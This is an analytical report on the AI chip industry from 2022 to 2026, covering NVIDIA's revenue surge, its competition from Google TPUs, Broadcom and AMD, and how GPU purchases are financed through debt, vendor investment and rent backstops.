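Mining left behind some companies that later became important to AI, the best known of which is CoreWeave. Its founders, Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, were commodities traders who used Bitcoin to bet on pool games and fantasy football, according to *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street's A.I. Bellwether* (2025). In a 2021 blog post quoted by Runtime, Intrator recalled that they set up their first GPU on a pool table in a Manhattan office in 2016 and used it to mine ether. They soon filled a garage and a warehouse with equipment, and in 2017 founded a mining company called Atlantic Crypto.

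After coin prices crashed, the founders of one cryptocurrency mining company renamed it CoreWeave and raised money to buy as many GPUs as they could from struggling miners, betting that AI developers would eventually need the chips. When generative AI took off at the end of 2022, CoreWeave was already renting out GPUs. It had raised $3.5 billion by May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and by the end of that year it had raised $12.9 billion in debt backed by its assets (Fortune, 2025).

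The old mining cards were probably not much use for training the largest AI models. Each card in a mining machine works alone and exchanges very little data, so a narrow connection is enough. GPUs training a large model have to exchange results constantly, and they need much more memory. A model with 175 billion weights takes up 350 gigabytes if each weight uses two bytes, and the original RTX 3080 had only 10 gigabytes. CoreWeave had to buy data center GPUs for this work, but its founders could still use what mining had taught them about running large numbers of chips that ran hot and used a lot of power.

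Bitcoin miners could not use their ASICs for AI. But they owned large sites with grid connections, which can take years to obtain. If an AI GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 100-megawatt mining site can power 50,000 GPUs.

Renting out a site can also give a miner a steadier income. Suppose a site earns $100 million a year from Bitcoin and spends $60 million on electricity, leaving $40 million before other costs. If the price of Bitcoin falls by 30%, the $40 million drops to $10 million. The miner could instead charge an AI company $40 million a year in rent and have it pay for its own electricity. That rent would not depend on Bitcoin's price. The number of new bitcoins per block also halves about every four years, most recently in April 2024, so miners regularly need either a higher price or lower costs to maintain their profits.

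But converting a site is expensive. A miner can put ASICs in a simple shed and switch them off when electricity is expensive, while AI customers expect backup power, fast networks and often liquid cooling. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* described Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that hosts CoreWeave's equipment, as trying to turn itself into a traditional data center operator. If it succeeds, its income will depend less on the price of Bitcoin and more on whether CoreWeave can keep paying the rent.

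## How AI demand remade NVIDIA, 2022 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, NVIDIA's gaming revenue had just fallen by more than half, and its Data Center revenue had been about $3.8 billion in each of the previous three quarters. In the three months to October 25, 2026, Data Center revenue was $107.6 billion, 28 times as much, and everything else NVIDIA sold brought in about $8.2 billion.

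### Ten years of revenue

The table gives figures from NVIDIA's annual reports, for fiscal years ending in late January, followed by its latest three quarters.

| Period | Total revenue | Data Center revenue | Gaming revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2017 | $6.9bn | $0.8bn | $4.1bn | 58.8% |
| Fiscal 2018 | $9.7bn | $1.9bn | $5.5bn | 59.9% |
| Fiscal 2019 | $11.7bn | $2.9bn | $6.2bn | 61.2% |
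| Fiscal 2020 | $10.9bn | $3.0bn | $5.5bn | 62.0% |
| Fiscal 2021 | $16.7bn | $6.7bn | $7.8bn | 62.3% |
| Fiscal 2022 | $26.9bn | $10.6bn | $12.5bn | 64.9% |
| Fiscal 2023 | $27.0bn | $15.0bn | $9.1bn | 56.9% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $60.9bn | $47.5bn | $10.4bn | 72.7% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5bn | $115.2bn | $11.4bn | 75.0% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9bn | $193.7bn | $16.0bn | 71.1% |
| Three months to April 26, 2026 | $81.6bn | $75.2bn | not reported | 74.9% |
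| Three months to July 26, 2026 | $96.2bn | $89.0bn | not reported | 75.0% |
| Three months to October 25, 2026 | $115.8bn | $107.6bn | not reported | 74.8% |

NVIDIA's gaming revenue nearly quadrupled in nine years and set a record in fiscal 2026. It rose 41% that year on demand for the new RTX 50 cards, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). But gaming's share of NVIDIA's total revenue fell from 59% to 7% over the nine years, because Data Center revenue grew more than 200-fold.

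NVIDIA stopped reporting gaming revenue separately in the quarter to April 2026 and now includes it in a line called Edge Computing. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) found that this line equals the old gaming, workstation, automotive and OEM lines combined. If miners started buying gaming cards again, investors would have even less information about those sales than they had in 2017.

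### From ChatGPT to Vera Rubin

AI companies need computing power to train a model and again each time someone uses it, a step called inference. A popular product therefore creates demand for chips long after training ends. Adding mining cards divided the same coins among more machines, whereas an AI company that adds a GPU can produce more tokens and earn more, as long as customers will pay for them.

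NVIDIA's sales began to surge about six months after ChatGPT's release. Data Center revenue fell to $3.62 billion in the quarter when ChatGPT came out, then recovered to $4.28 billion in the next. On May 24, 2023, NVIDIA forecast total revenue of $11.0 billion for the three months to July. Analysts had expected about $7.2 billion, and the company had never had a quarter above $8.3 billion. Its shares rose 24% the next day. Total revenue for the quarter came to $13.5 billion, as Data Center revenue more than doubled from the previous quarter.

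NVIDIA was fortunate that the H100, the main chip of its Hopper generation, had started shipping a few months before ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that NVIDIA sold about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, 57,000 in the first quarter of 2023 and 550,000 in the first quarter of 2024, including an upgraded version called the H200. Epoch puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, compared with $12,000 for its predecessor, the A100, and the H100 can do about three times as much arithmetic. Customers therefore got roughly 50% more computing power per dollar, while NVIDIA took in twice as much per chip. NVIDIA reported revenue of $22.1 billion for the three months to January 2024, up 265% from a year earlier.

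Blackwell, the next generation, began shipping in quantity in late 2024. Growth slowed during the changeover and as US export rules cut off sales to China. Revenue rose just 6% between the April and July quarters of 2025, to $46.7 billion, then grew by about 20% every quarter. Customers moved to Blackwell quickly. Hopper, in its thirteenth quarter, brought in only about $2 billion in the October 2025 quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. An upgraded system, the GB300, accounted for about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*.

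NVIDIA's year-on-year revenue growth rose from 56% in the quarter to July 2025 to 106% in the quarter to July 2026, which is very unusual for a company of this size. Growth was 103% in the October quarter, when NVIDIA shipped the first systems of its latest generation, Vera Rubin. Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that the company did not disclose how many systems it shipped or their average price, so it is unclear how much of the $19.6 billion increase over the previous quarter came from Rubin.

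NVIDIA's forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 would mean growth of 91% from a year earlier, even with the extra week. But the company tends to forecast cautiously. It beat the midpoints of its last three forecasts by 5%, 6% and 7%, and if it beats this one by 7%, growth will be about 104%.

### What customers were paying for

NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross profit of $72.1 billion for the quarter to July 2026. Its largest rival, Broadcom, which makes custom AI chips for Google and others, had AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion in roughly the same months, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. NVIDIA's gross profit was more than four times that revenue. Its operating expenses were only $8.4 billion, although it spent nearly as much on research in those three months as in all of fiscal 2023.

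NVIDIA earned these profits even though AMD charged less for the same computing speed. Epoch AI compares chips in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's maximum speed at low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic as a number of H100s. AMD's MI300X was worth about 1.3 H100s on this measure and cost about $12,500, or around $9,500 per H100-equivalent, while NVIDIA charged $25,000 for an H100. Yet Epoch estimates that in the third quarter of 2024, NVIDIA sold about 790,000 H100s and H200s while AMD sold 94,000 MI300Xs.

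Epoch AI warns that H100-equivalents don't account for differences in memory and software stability between chips. These differences, along with networking and the ability to deliver on time, explain much of why buyers paid more than twice as much per unit of arithmetic performance.

A shortage also raises prices by itself, and its effect can be hard to distinguish from that of a lasting advantage. NVIDIA already had CUDA and its networking business in fiscal 2022, when its gross margin was 65%. The rise to about 75% came with the shift from gaming to data centers and with demand that suppliers could not meet. According to VectorShift, in October 2025 cloud companies had sold out of computing time and NVIDIA's older GPUs were fully in use. Some of the ten-point increase could disappear in a glut even if NVIDIA's products remained the best.

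### CUDA and its libraries

CUDA, which NVIDIA has developed since 2006, makes the company's GPUs the easiest choice for most programmers. According to its annual report, more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and NVIDIA's other tools, and NVIDIA computing supports 6,000 applications. More than half of NVIDIA's engineers work on software.

This advantage grows as more people use NVIDIA's chips. When a researcher publishes a program written on an NVIDIA GPU, anyone with a similar GPU can run it right away. To run it on another company's chip, engineers may have to replace missing routines, tune the program again and check that it still gives the right answers. So the next researcher also buys from NVIDIA and writes more software for its chips.

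The cost of moving to another chip is largely fixed, though, so it deters small customers more than large ones. Suppose a rival's system is 20% cheaper and moving the software costs $50 million. Switching would then save money only for a company that spends more than $250 million on chips. One that spends $100 million would save $20 million on chips, less than the cost of the move, while one that spends $10 billion would save $2 billion.

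CUDA therefore does the least to stop the companies that buy the most chips from leaving NVIDIA, and several of them already use alternatives. Anthropic runs its Claude models on over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs (Peake, *AI Chip Architectures*). In October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs too (Parekh 2026, *AI*). People who use Claude over the internet don't need to know which chip produced the answer, so CUDA gives them no reason to prefer NVIDIA. AI models that write code should also make it cheaper to move software between chips.

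### Networks that join thousands of chips

During training, GPUs must exchange results at each step before any of them can start the next. If a step takes 8 milliseconds of computing and 2 milliseconds of waiting for data, the GPUs are idle 20% of the time. A network twice as fast would cut the step from 10 milliseconds to 9, so the same chips would do 11% more work. For a customer with 100,000 GPUs at $25,000 each, that is worth as much as another $280 million of GPUs.

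NVIDIA can therefore charge a lot for a good network. Its NVLink connections join the GPUs in a rack, and its InfiniBand and Ethernet equipment, which grew out of the Mellanox purchase, joins racks into clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Networking revenue was $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, up 162% from a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Two quarters later it was $14.8 billion, up 199% from a year earlier, while revenue from computing products grew 77% (NVIDIA, 2026). Over that year, networking supplied more than a quarter of the growth in Data Center revenue, and its share of that revenue rose from 13% to 20%.

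NVIDIA's sales remain strong, but it has begun opening its network to other companies' processors. In fiscal 2026 it introduced NVLink Fusion, which lets cloud companies attach their own custom chips to NVIDIA's platform, so NVIDIA can still earn money from a customer that replaces its GPUs. NVIDIA would have less reason to offer this if it expected customers to keep buying only its processors. But Google does not need NVIDIA's network for its TPUs, and Broadcom sells both custom chips and networking equipment.

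### Selling whole systems

In 2016 NVIDIA's DGX-1 held eight GPUs. The main unit NVIDIA now sells to data centers is a rack of 72 GPUs that work on a model together, along with CPUs, switches and cables. Buying a complete rack saves customers from integrating parts from several suppliers, which matters when a delay leaves billions of dollars of equipment idle. NVIDIA also earns revenue that would otherwise go to makers of CPUs and switches, and its engineers can improve the whole rack at once, for example by designing a GPU that relies on faster links to its neighbors.

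Whole systems can be less profitable per dollar of sales because they contain more parts that NVIDIA has to buy from others. Gross margin fell from 75.0% to 71.1% in fiscal 2026, and The Energy Mag reports that NVIDIA attributed this partly to the move from Hopper systems to broader Blackwell ones. The $4.5 billion charge for the H20, its restricted chip for China, accounts for about 2.1 points of the 3.9-point drop, and the new systems and all other factors account for the remaining 1.8. NVIDIA (2026) reported that margin was back at 75.0% in the quarter to January 2026, and it has stayed within 0.2 points of that since. Blackwood still advises watching the mix of parts and the cost of memory.

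NVIDIA's competitors have started selling complete systems too. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported that Google would sell TPU systems to several outside customers instead of only renting them through its cloud. Broadcom has agreed to supply Google with networking components for its next AI racks, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*.

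### Early claims on packaging and memory

An AI processor has to exchange data with its memory extremely fast. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips and mount the stacks next to the processor on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does most of this packaging, and both it and the memory makers need a long time to add capacity.

If TSMC can package 100,000 processors a month and NVIDIA has reserved capacity for 60,000, all its rivals together can ship at most 40,000, however good their designs are. VectorShift's summary of the earnings call for the October 2025 quarter lists memory, chip manufacturing, power and financing among the constraints on supply. NVIDIA's size and willingness to commit money early helped it secure supply before its rivals. It has kept making such deals, and in 2026 it announced a multiyear partnership with SK Hynix on memory and agreements with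 Coherent, Corning and Lumentum on optical parts.

Google and Broadcom seem to have gotten around this obstacle. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in a single quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That increase required much more packaging and memory. NVIDIA's reservations can still slow down smaller competitors.

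### A new generation every year

NVIDIA used to release a new generation of data center chips about every two years. It now releases a new or improved one every year, with Blackwell in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026.

NVIDIA's frequent releases make it hard for a company that takes three years to develop a chip to compete. Suppose the company aims to do twice as much work per dollar as NVIDIA's current product. If NVIDIA improves on that measure by 50% a year, its own chips will do 3.4 times as much work per dollar by the time the competitor's chip arrives. Frequent releases also give existing customers a reason to buy again, since a new chip does more work with the same power and floor space.

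The schedule is risky for NVIDIA as well. The company has to switch production every year, and a flaw or delay could leave it with unsold stock of the old generation just as customers start waiting for the new one, as happened with Pascal and Turing gaming cards in 2018. So far it has kept to the schedule, and it started shipping Rubin in the second half of the fiscal year, as it had forecast in February 2026.

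Google has also been releasing a new TPU about once a year, and in 2026 it may have been slightly ahead of NVIDIA. Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i in the quarter that ended in early August, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, while NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said the TPU 8i matched or beat Vera Rubin. He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs suggests that any gap is small enough for a demanding customer to accept.

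NVIDIA has also conceded that GPUs may not be best for every kind of inference. It spent about $20 billion, by Peake's account, to take over the team of Groq, a startup that designed chips specifically for running models. By August 2026, NVIDIA had a Groq-based product in full production.

### The rivals in 2026

Google is NVIDIA's strongest challenger. Broadcom shipped 800,000 TPUs in its quarter to early August. Together they had the computing power of about 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. Oracle has become the first major cloud company outside Google to offer TPUs, according to Parekh. Anthropic has roughly $400 billion in computing commitments tied to TPUs, according to the filing for its share sale. Much of that is for future years, including an agreement for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity that starts in 2027.

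Broadcom benefits from most of this and also makes chips for companies that want their own designs. Its shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are growing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose 221% in the year to its third quarter, and it expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter. NVIDIA's Data Center revenue rose 117% over nearly the same year. Broadcom's share of the two companies' combined AI sales rose from about 11% to 16%. But NVIDIA started from a much higher level, so it added $48 billion in quarterly revenue while Broadcom added less than $12 billion.

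Amazon mostly uses Trainium in its own data centers and rents it to cloud customers, so it doesn't report chip sales as NVIDIA does. The million chips running Claude show that Trainium works at scale, though much of that success depends on one customer. OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. If each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, as in the earlier example of a converted mining site, 12 gigawatts would power 6 million GPUs. The commitments are spread over several years, and AMD has yet to deliver most of the chips.

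Chinese chipmakers threaten NVIDIA mainly in China, where US export controls keep out its best products. NVIDIA now assumes no revenue from data center processors there in its forecasts. Even when it could sell the H20, it did not get the large orders it had hoped for, partly because local competition had improved. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, shipped about 112,500 AI chips a quarter in 2024, with the combined computing power of 45,000 H100s. Chinese makers are still far behind. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

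A customer may benefit from these alternatives without buying any. SemiAnalysis argues that TPUs are so cheap to run that a company gains from adopting them even before it turns one on, presumably because NVIDIA will offer better terms to a customer who can switch. NVIDIA's gross margin isn't falling, which suggests that it isn't cutting prices in response, but it can make concessions that don't affect gross margin, such as investing in a customer.

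### What "market share" measures

Estimates of NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's data for the third quarter of 2024 allow three calculations of that share for the same chips.

| July to September 2024 | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | $23.1bn |
| Google (TPU) | 559,000 | 183,000 | $2.1bn |
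| Amazon (Trainium) | 375,000 | 132,000 | $0.5bn |
| AMD | 142,000 | 169,000 | $1.5bn |
| Huawei | 112,500 | 45,000 | $1.8bn |
| NVIDIA's share | 47% | 61% | 80% |

NVIDIA made fewer than half of the chips but got about four-fifths of the money. Each of its processors was more powerful than most others, and it charged more for the same amount of computation. The last column exaggerates the gap somewhat, because NVIDIA's and AMD's figures are what customers paid, while Google's and Amazon's are closer to what those companies spent to obtain chips for their own use. Amazon's figure also leaves out its older chips, for which Epoch gives no price.

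In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that NVIDIA's chips provided over 60% of total computing power. This share changes slowly because the total includes all the chips sold since 2022, so a rival could win half of new sales and still have a small share of the total for a while. Epoch's *Methodology* also describes estimates of how much of the world's packaging, memory and chip manufacturing capacity each designer uses. These show which designers are competing for scarce supplies, but a designer that makes better use of the same memory would sell more computing power than its share of supplies suggests.

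A rough calculation suggests that Google's share of new sales rose from 13% in the third quarter of 2024 to a little over 25% in the quarter to July 2026. The five companies in the table sold about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in the 2024 quarter. If sales have since grown 2.5-fold a year, they would have been around 7.3 million in the 2026 quarter, including Broadcom's 2 million. But Google's share was only about 17% in the quarter before the latest jump, so much of the gain came in a single quarter.

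### Why revenue sped up while growth in computing power slowed

In October 2026, Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The estimate covers chips from all makers and measures their computing power, not sales revenue.

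NVIDIA's revenue growth depends on how much computing power it sells and on what it earns per unit:

growth in revenue = growth in computing power sold × change in revenue per unit of computing power

Data Center revenue grew 56% in the year to July 2025 and 117% in the year to July 2026. If the computing power of NVIDIA's chips grew 2.5-fold in both years, like the world total, its revenue per unit of computing power fell by 37% in the first year and 13% in the second. In that case, revenue growth doubled because prices fell more slowly. If NVIDIA lost some of its share to TPUs in the second year, it sold less computing power than this assumes, and its revenue per unit fell by less than 13%.

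Revenue per unit could hold up for several reasons. NVIDIA sold more networking with each GPU, which adds revenue but no arithmetic capacity. Buyers were also competing for scarce chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. Newer chips have also improved more at running AI agents than their gains in arithmetic speed suggest. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A customer who sells tokens will pay more for a chip that produces more of them, even if its arithmetic speed is the same.

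Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant, and it noted that they might reflect a lull between product generations. Its data ended in July, before NVIDIA recorded any Rubin sales. Rubin should increase the computing power sold, perhaps by more than it increases revenue, since each dollar buys more computing power.

A 2.5-fold annual rise is still very fast, but the investment accelerator makes it hard to sustain. By Li's figure, 100 units of AI computing power worldwide would become 260 in a year, so buyers would add 160. If they added another 160 the next year, the total would grow by 62%, to 420. If it grew any more slowly, chipmakers would sell less computing power than the year before, not counting replacements for old chips. And if the price per unit fell by another 13%, total computing power would have to grow by about 71%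 to keep the industry's revenue from falling.

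## Who buys the AI chips and how they pay

When a business pays for an AI service, its money goes first to an AI laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The laboratory spends much of it on computing time from a cloud company. The cloud company buys servers from a manufacturer such as Hon Hai, which buys the chips from NVIDIA. But companies order the chips well before customers' money arrives to pay for them. A cloud company has to buy GPUs before it can rent them out, and laboratories use a lot of computing power to develop models that have no customers yet. To cover these early costs, the largest cloud companies mostly use their profits, smaller ones borrow, laboratories sell shares, and NVIDIA now supplies some of the money.

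### Hyperscalers and everyone else

NVIDIA divides its Data Center revenue into two lines. Hyperscale covers the largest cloud and internet companies. AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise covers all other data center customers, including governments, ordinary businesses and neoclouds (newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out GPUs). The figures below come from NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* and, for October, from secwatch.observer.

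| Three months ended | Hyperscale | Other data center customers | Edge Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 27, 2025 | $24.2bn | $16.9bn | $5.6bn | $46.7bn |
| April 26, 2026 | $43.1bn | $32.2bn | $6.4bn | $81.6bn |
| July 26, 2026 | $48.7bn | $40.3bn | $7.2bn | $96.2bn |
| October 25, 2026 | $60.1bn | $47.5bn | $8.2bn | $115.8bn |

Hyperscalers accounted for 52% of revenue in the October quarter and other data center customers for 41%. Sales to these other customers rose 195% in a year, against about 71% for hyperscalers, but the gap is exaggerated because their purchases had dipped a year earlier. Since the quarter to July 2025, sales to them have grown 2.8-fold and sales to hyperscalers 2.5-fold.

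Kress has used the growth of the second line to rebut talk of an AI bubble, as Fortune (2026) reported. A wider customer base would make NVIDIA safer, since a few hyperscalers could all cut spending at once, and several design their own chips. But the base is narrower than it looks from the two lines. NVIDIA lists hyperscalers that use AI clouds among the sources of the second line's growth. When Microsoft rents GPUs from a neocloud, NVIDIA counts the sale of those GPUs under the neocloud, in the second line. If a quarter of the second line's October revenue came from such arrangements, hyperscalers would account for 67% of Data Center revenue instead of 56%. NVIDIA doesn't publish the actual share. In the July quarter, it also moved one unnamed company into Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed.

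NVIDIA doesn't report revenue from AI laboratories separately, because they get most of their computing power through cloud companies in both groups. Kress expects the laboratories to contribute about a quarter of NVIDIA's business next year (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Blackwood points out that NVIDIA also doesn't separate chips for training from chips for inference. Investors therefore can't tell how much of its revenue depends on people using AI today and how much on laboratories' plans for new models.

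As another measure of concentration, NVIDIA's annual reports list the revenue share of each direct customer that accounts for at least 10% of the total. In fiscal 2025 there were three, with 12%, 11% and 11%. A direct customer is whoever buys from NVIDIA, often a server maker rather than the company that will run the chips. Three large server makers could all be filling orders for the same hyperscaler, or one of them could be supplying 20 small cloud providers. The figures are therefore useful for judging who owes NVIDIA money, but of little use for judging whose demand it depends on.

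### What Edge Computing hides

In the quarter to July 2025, gaming made up $4.29 billion of the $5.65 billion in revenue that NVIDIA now groups under Edge Computing. A year later, Edge Computing revenue had grown 27%, to $7.2 billion. NVIDIA attributed the growth to strong workstation sales. Slower sales of consumer PCs, which had become more expensive as memory prices rose, partly offset those gains.

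If gaming revenue stayed level over that year, revenue from everything else in the line must have more than doubled, from $1.36 billion to $2.9 billion. NVIDIA's explanation suggests that gaming did worse than the rest of the line, but an investor can't tell whether gaming revenue rose or fell. The missing detail matters less than it would have in 2018, since the whole line is now 7% of revenue.

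### Paying from profits

Hyperscalers can buy chips with money from advertising, online shopping and office software. By early 2026, however, their planned capital spending had grown to about as much as the cash their operations generated. The table compares three hyperscalers' cash from operations in 2025 with the capital spending they announced in their results that winter. It leaves out Microsoft, whose fiscal year ends in June.

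| Company | Cash from operations, 2025 | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $140bn | about $200bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $165bn | $175bn–$185bn |
| Meta | $116bn | $115bn–$135bn |
| Total | $421bn | $490bn–$520bn |

Operating cash flow usually grows each year, so the real shortfall should be smaller than the table shows. Capital spending also covers land, buildings and chips from companies other than NVIDIA, including Google's TPUs. Still, plans this large leave little for dividends or share buybacks, and Amazon's would have taken 143% of the previous year's operating cash flow.

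Hyperscalers had paid for most AI construction from their cash flow until Oracle, then Meta and then Google turned to debt, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). Hyperscalers also rent data centers that other companies build for them. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the rating agency Moody's had counted $662 billion of such leases that had not yet begun and so did not appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets.

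A hyperscaler is a very safe debtor because it could lose money on its GPUs and still pay its bills. But it may not be a steady customer, since no loan contract obliges it to keep expanding and it can cut next year's orders whenever its managers or shareholders lose patience with the spending.

### Borrowing against GPUs

A neocloud has no such profits to draw on. It typically borrows 70% to 80% of the price of its GPUs, with the chips as security. But the chips lose value quickly, so lenders care more about who has promised to rent them. As of mid-2026, according to Nishball and colleagues, lenders wanted a rental contract or a guarantee from a hyperscaler with a good credit rating, most often for five years. The contract is usually "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes the rent whether or not it uses the machines.

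The customer's credit rating makes a large difference to the cost of borrowing. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of an $8.5 billion loan supported by Meta's commitment, when Meta's own bonds yielded about 5.0%. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, backed only by its own promise to repay, yielded around 10%.

Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of systems with a $75 million loan and repays it in equal annual payments over five years. At 5.9% it pays $17.8 million a year, and at 10% it pays $19.8 million. Lenders want its annual cash income, after running costs, to be at least 1.3 times the payment, or $23.1 million at the lower rate. If running costs are $8 million a year, the neocloud needs $31.1 million in annual rent. If rent then fell 20%, it would have $16.9 million left after running costs, less than the $17.8 million it owes the lender that year.

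After two years this neocloud would still owe $47.5 million. If NVIDIA's yearly releases pushed the systems' resale value below 47.5% of the original price, selling them would not repay the loan. A fixed-price contract protects the neocloud and the lender only while the customer can pay.

Nishball and colleagues expect AI debt to exceed $7 trillion by 2029, which would make it the second-largest market for asset-backed debt in the United States, after mortgages. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data and advice to GPU lenders and so has an interest in a large forecast, which makes the forecast less reliable than their account of how the loans work.

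### The laboratories' promises

Many of the rental contracts behind these loans are, directly or indirectly, with a few AI laboratories. In a securities filing of November 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though this was a looser total than one in a securities filing.

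Much of this money will not reach NVIDIA. Google's TPUs account for roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments, and the rest also has to pay for buildings, electricity and the cloud companies' profits. The commitments also span many years, during which the laboratories expect to grow.

NVIDIA benefits from AI laboratories' promises to rent computing power years before the laboratories pay most of the rent. A laboratory's promise to rent until 2031 lets a cloud company borrow in 2026 and order the chips at once, and NVIDIA can record the revenue when it delivers them. If the laboratory breaks its promise in 2029, NVIDIA's 2026 revenue is unaffected, but the default can ruin the cloud company and deter lenders from financing the next order.

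### One dollar out and two dollars back

NVIDIA has begun to help its customers pay through vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts.

Suppose NVIDIA buys $1 of new shares in an AI laboratory. The laboratory signs a five-year contract to rent computing power from a neocloud for $1 a year, and spends NVIDIA's dollar on the first year's rent. The neocloud uses the contract to borrow $2.25, adds 75 cents of its own and buys $3 of equipment. If two-thirds of that goes to NVIDIA, it records $2 of revenue and, at a gross margin of 75%, $1.50 of gross profit. The dollar it invested doesn't count as a cost, because NVIDIA has exchanged cash for shares.

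The laboratory still owes $4 in rent, which has to come from its customers or other investors. If the laboratory fails after a year, NVIDIA's shares in it may be worthless, but NVIDIA keeps the $1.50. The neocloud and its lender take most of the loss and are left with used GPUs, which they may sell or rent out in competition with new ones.

The example shows how $1 can support $2 of orders, but not whether that dollar caused them. If another investor would have put in the same dollar, the laboratory would have signed the same contract and NVIDIA's sales would have been the same.

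A November 2025 deal had a similar structure. NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud, Azure (Fortune, 2025). Azure buys many of its chips from NVIDIA.

### What became of the OpenAI plan

The largest proposal of this kind came in September 2025, when NVIDIA and OpenAI signed a letter of intent. NVIDIA would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. The companies did not sign a contract on those terms, and in February 2026 NVIDIA instead agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round. By July, NVIDIA had outstanding promises to buy a total of $25 billion in shares across all companies.

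In August 2026 NVIDIA also supported OpenAI by agreeing to guarantee part of the cost of a 4.25-gigawatt data center site in Ohio, which SB Energy is building and OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The guarantee covers data center buildings, power and transmission, and caps NVIDIA's liability at $105 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*. It takes effect in phases, which NVIDIA expects to begin in fiscal 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

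In return, the site will hold only NVIDIA systems, with limited exceptions. NVIDIA estimates that each generation of equipment there could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At a gross margin of 72%, each generation would yield $108 billion to $144 billion in gross profit, more than the entire guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't cover the chips, which someone still has to finance. If OpenAI ran into trouble after SB Energy finished the buildings but before the chips arrived, NVIDIA could owe money on a site that had earned it very little.

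As of October 25, 2026, NVIDIA could owe up to $118 billion under all its guarantees but had paid nothing on them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Guarantees unrelated to the Ohio site had therefore grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion since the summer.

### How NVIDIA guarantees a neocloud's rent

NVIDIA also promises some neoclouds a minimum income, an arrangement known as a backstop. If a neocloud can't find customers at a good price, NVIDIA will rent the GPUs itself at rates agreed in advance, typically for six years. The bank lending to the neocloud can then rely on NVIDIA's credit rating, which is much better than the neocloud's. When rents are above the minimum, NVIDIA takes a share of the difference.

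In Nishball and colleagues' example, the first-year minimum is $3.68 per GPU-hour and NVIDIA's share is 40%. The first row below uses their market rent for a GB300, and the other rows apply the same terms to lower rents. The last row assumes that NVIDIA rents the GPU out again at the market rate.

| Market rent per hour | Neocloud receives | NVIDIA gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $5.52 | +$1.23 |
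| $4.50 | $4.17 | +$0.33 |
| $3.68 | $3.68 | none |
| $2.50 | $3.68 | −$1.18 |

On 100,000 GPUs, the loss in the last row would come to about $1 billion a year. NVIDIA could use some of the machines for its own research. As of July 2026, it had agreed to spend $29 billion on cloud services for such work, so it was renting computing power from companies that buy its chips even without a backstop.

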